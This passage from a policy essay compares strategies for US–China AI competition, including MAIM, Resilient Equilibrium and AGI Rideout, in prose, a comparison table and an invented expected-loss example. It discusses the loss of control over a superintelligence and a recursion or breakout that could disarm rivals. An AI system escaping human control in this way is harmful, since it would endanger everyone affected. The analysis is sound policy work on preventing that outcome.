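Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Mazarr accepts that they trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so the United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and hide, disperse and defend its AI facilities. It would also protect critical infrastructure and prepare the public for disruption, because he worries more about a growing series of terrorist attacks and AI accidents than about sudden domination by a rival.

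The plan depends on gradual progress. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change everything, and a country might break its promise not to attack at the first report that a rival had reached one. Two parts of the plan also conflict, because if both countries adopted it, each would be trying to discover the very information the other was trying to hide.

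Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy has a similar emphasis. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons, which may change quickly. Their priority is to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders. They are not trying to win the race or slow it down.

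Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an economic argument for resilience. He compares AI competition to a marathon, since countries accumulate the gains from AI, minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, over time. A country that handles accidents well could eventually do better than one with slightly stronger models.

Because Rideout puts no limit on AI development, it would do little to prevent a reckless recursion. Resilience helps a country recover from a power cut or a cyberattack, but perhaps not from a superintelligence that nobody controls. Some countermeasures could also alarm a rival, as missile defences did in the Cold War.

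The table compares these proposals with MAIM.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who enforces it | AI infrastructure | Main failure it risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAIM | Bids for dominance, especially a recursion | Each rival | Visible and exposed | An attack based on a false alarm |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium | All large training runs | Allied states, by airstrike if necessary | Large clusters shut down | War with a nuclear-armed holdout |
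| US–China agreement | Training above fixed limits, and some research | A joint council and its members | Concentrated and monitored | Governments never adopt it, or one leaves |
| Earlier red lines | Advanced chip production or large data centres | Each rival | Much smaller | States refuse to give up what they have |
| Threat of Sabotage | AI above a tolerated level | Each rival | Exposed, perhaps partly dismantled | Breakout becomes too fast |
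| Manheim's agreement | Breaking other AI rules | The future superintelligence | Unchanged | The AI doesn't care |
| Refusal of MAIM | Sabotage | The leading state | Hardened and hidden | An attack before the hardening is finished |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Attacks on AI projects | Both states, through pledges and retaliation | Dispersed and protected | A sudden breakthrough |
| AGI Rideout | Nothing in AI development | No one | Resilient | Loss of control |

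### Exposed or protected projects

Defenders of MAIM want AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, while Mazarr wants to protect them, as do Frelinger and Mueller. Both sides say their approach would calm frightened governments, and both appeal to the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a protected AI project to a missile defence, which threatened the nuclear balance, whereas Mazarr's comparison is closer to a hardened missile silo, which made that balance more stable.

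Which comparison is better depends on what the project can become. A missile in a silo can retaliate, but it can't turn into a means of disarming the enemy, whereas an AI project might if a recursion succeeded. If AI produces only gradual and uneven advantages, protecting it is much like protecting any other important industry.

The two sides also focus on different fears, since protection makes a state less afraid of being attacked and exposure makes it less afraid of what its rival is building. Suppose Chinese leaders would count an American attack on their AI industry as a loss of 20 and an unstoppable American breakthrough as a loss of 100. If both countries leave their projects exposed, the leaders estimate a 20 percent chance of an attack and a 2 percent chance of such a breakthrough, for a total expected loss of 6. If both protect their projects, the chance of an attack falls to 5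 percent, and the expected loss from an attack falls to 1. Protection is then more reassuring only if the chance of an unstoppable breakthrough stays below 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities tend to prefer exposure and people who expect slow progress tend to prefer protection.

Some of Mazarr's measures are compatible with MAIM. Better security for hospitals, power grids and water systems would reduce the damage from misused AI without making an intelligence recursion harder to stop. The two proposals conflict over the largest AI projects.

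Either approach works best if both countries take it. If the United States protected its projects while China's remained exposed, China would have reason to fear both an attack and an American breakthrough. Trump's June 2026 order moves American policy towards protection, and China has much less computing power to disperse. To avoid a dangerous gap, the two countries would have to harden their projects at a similar pace, and each would need a way to check the other's progress.
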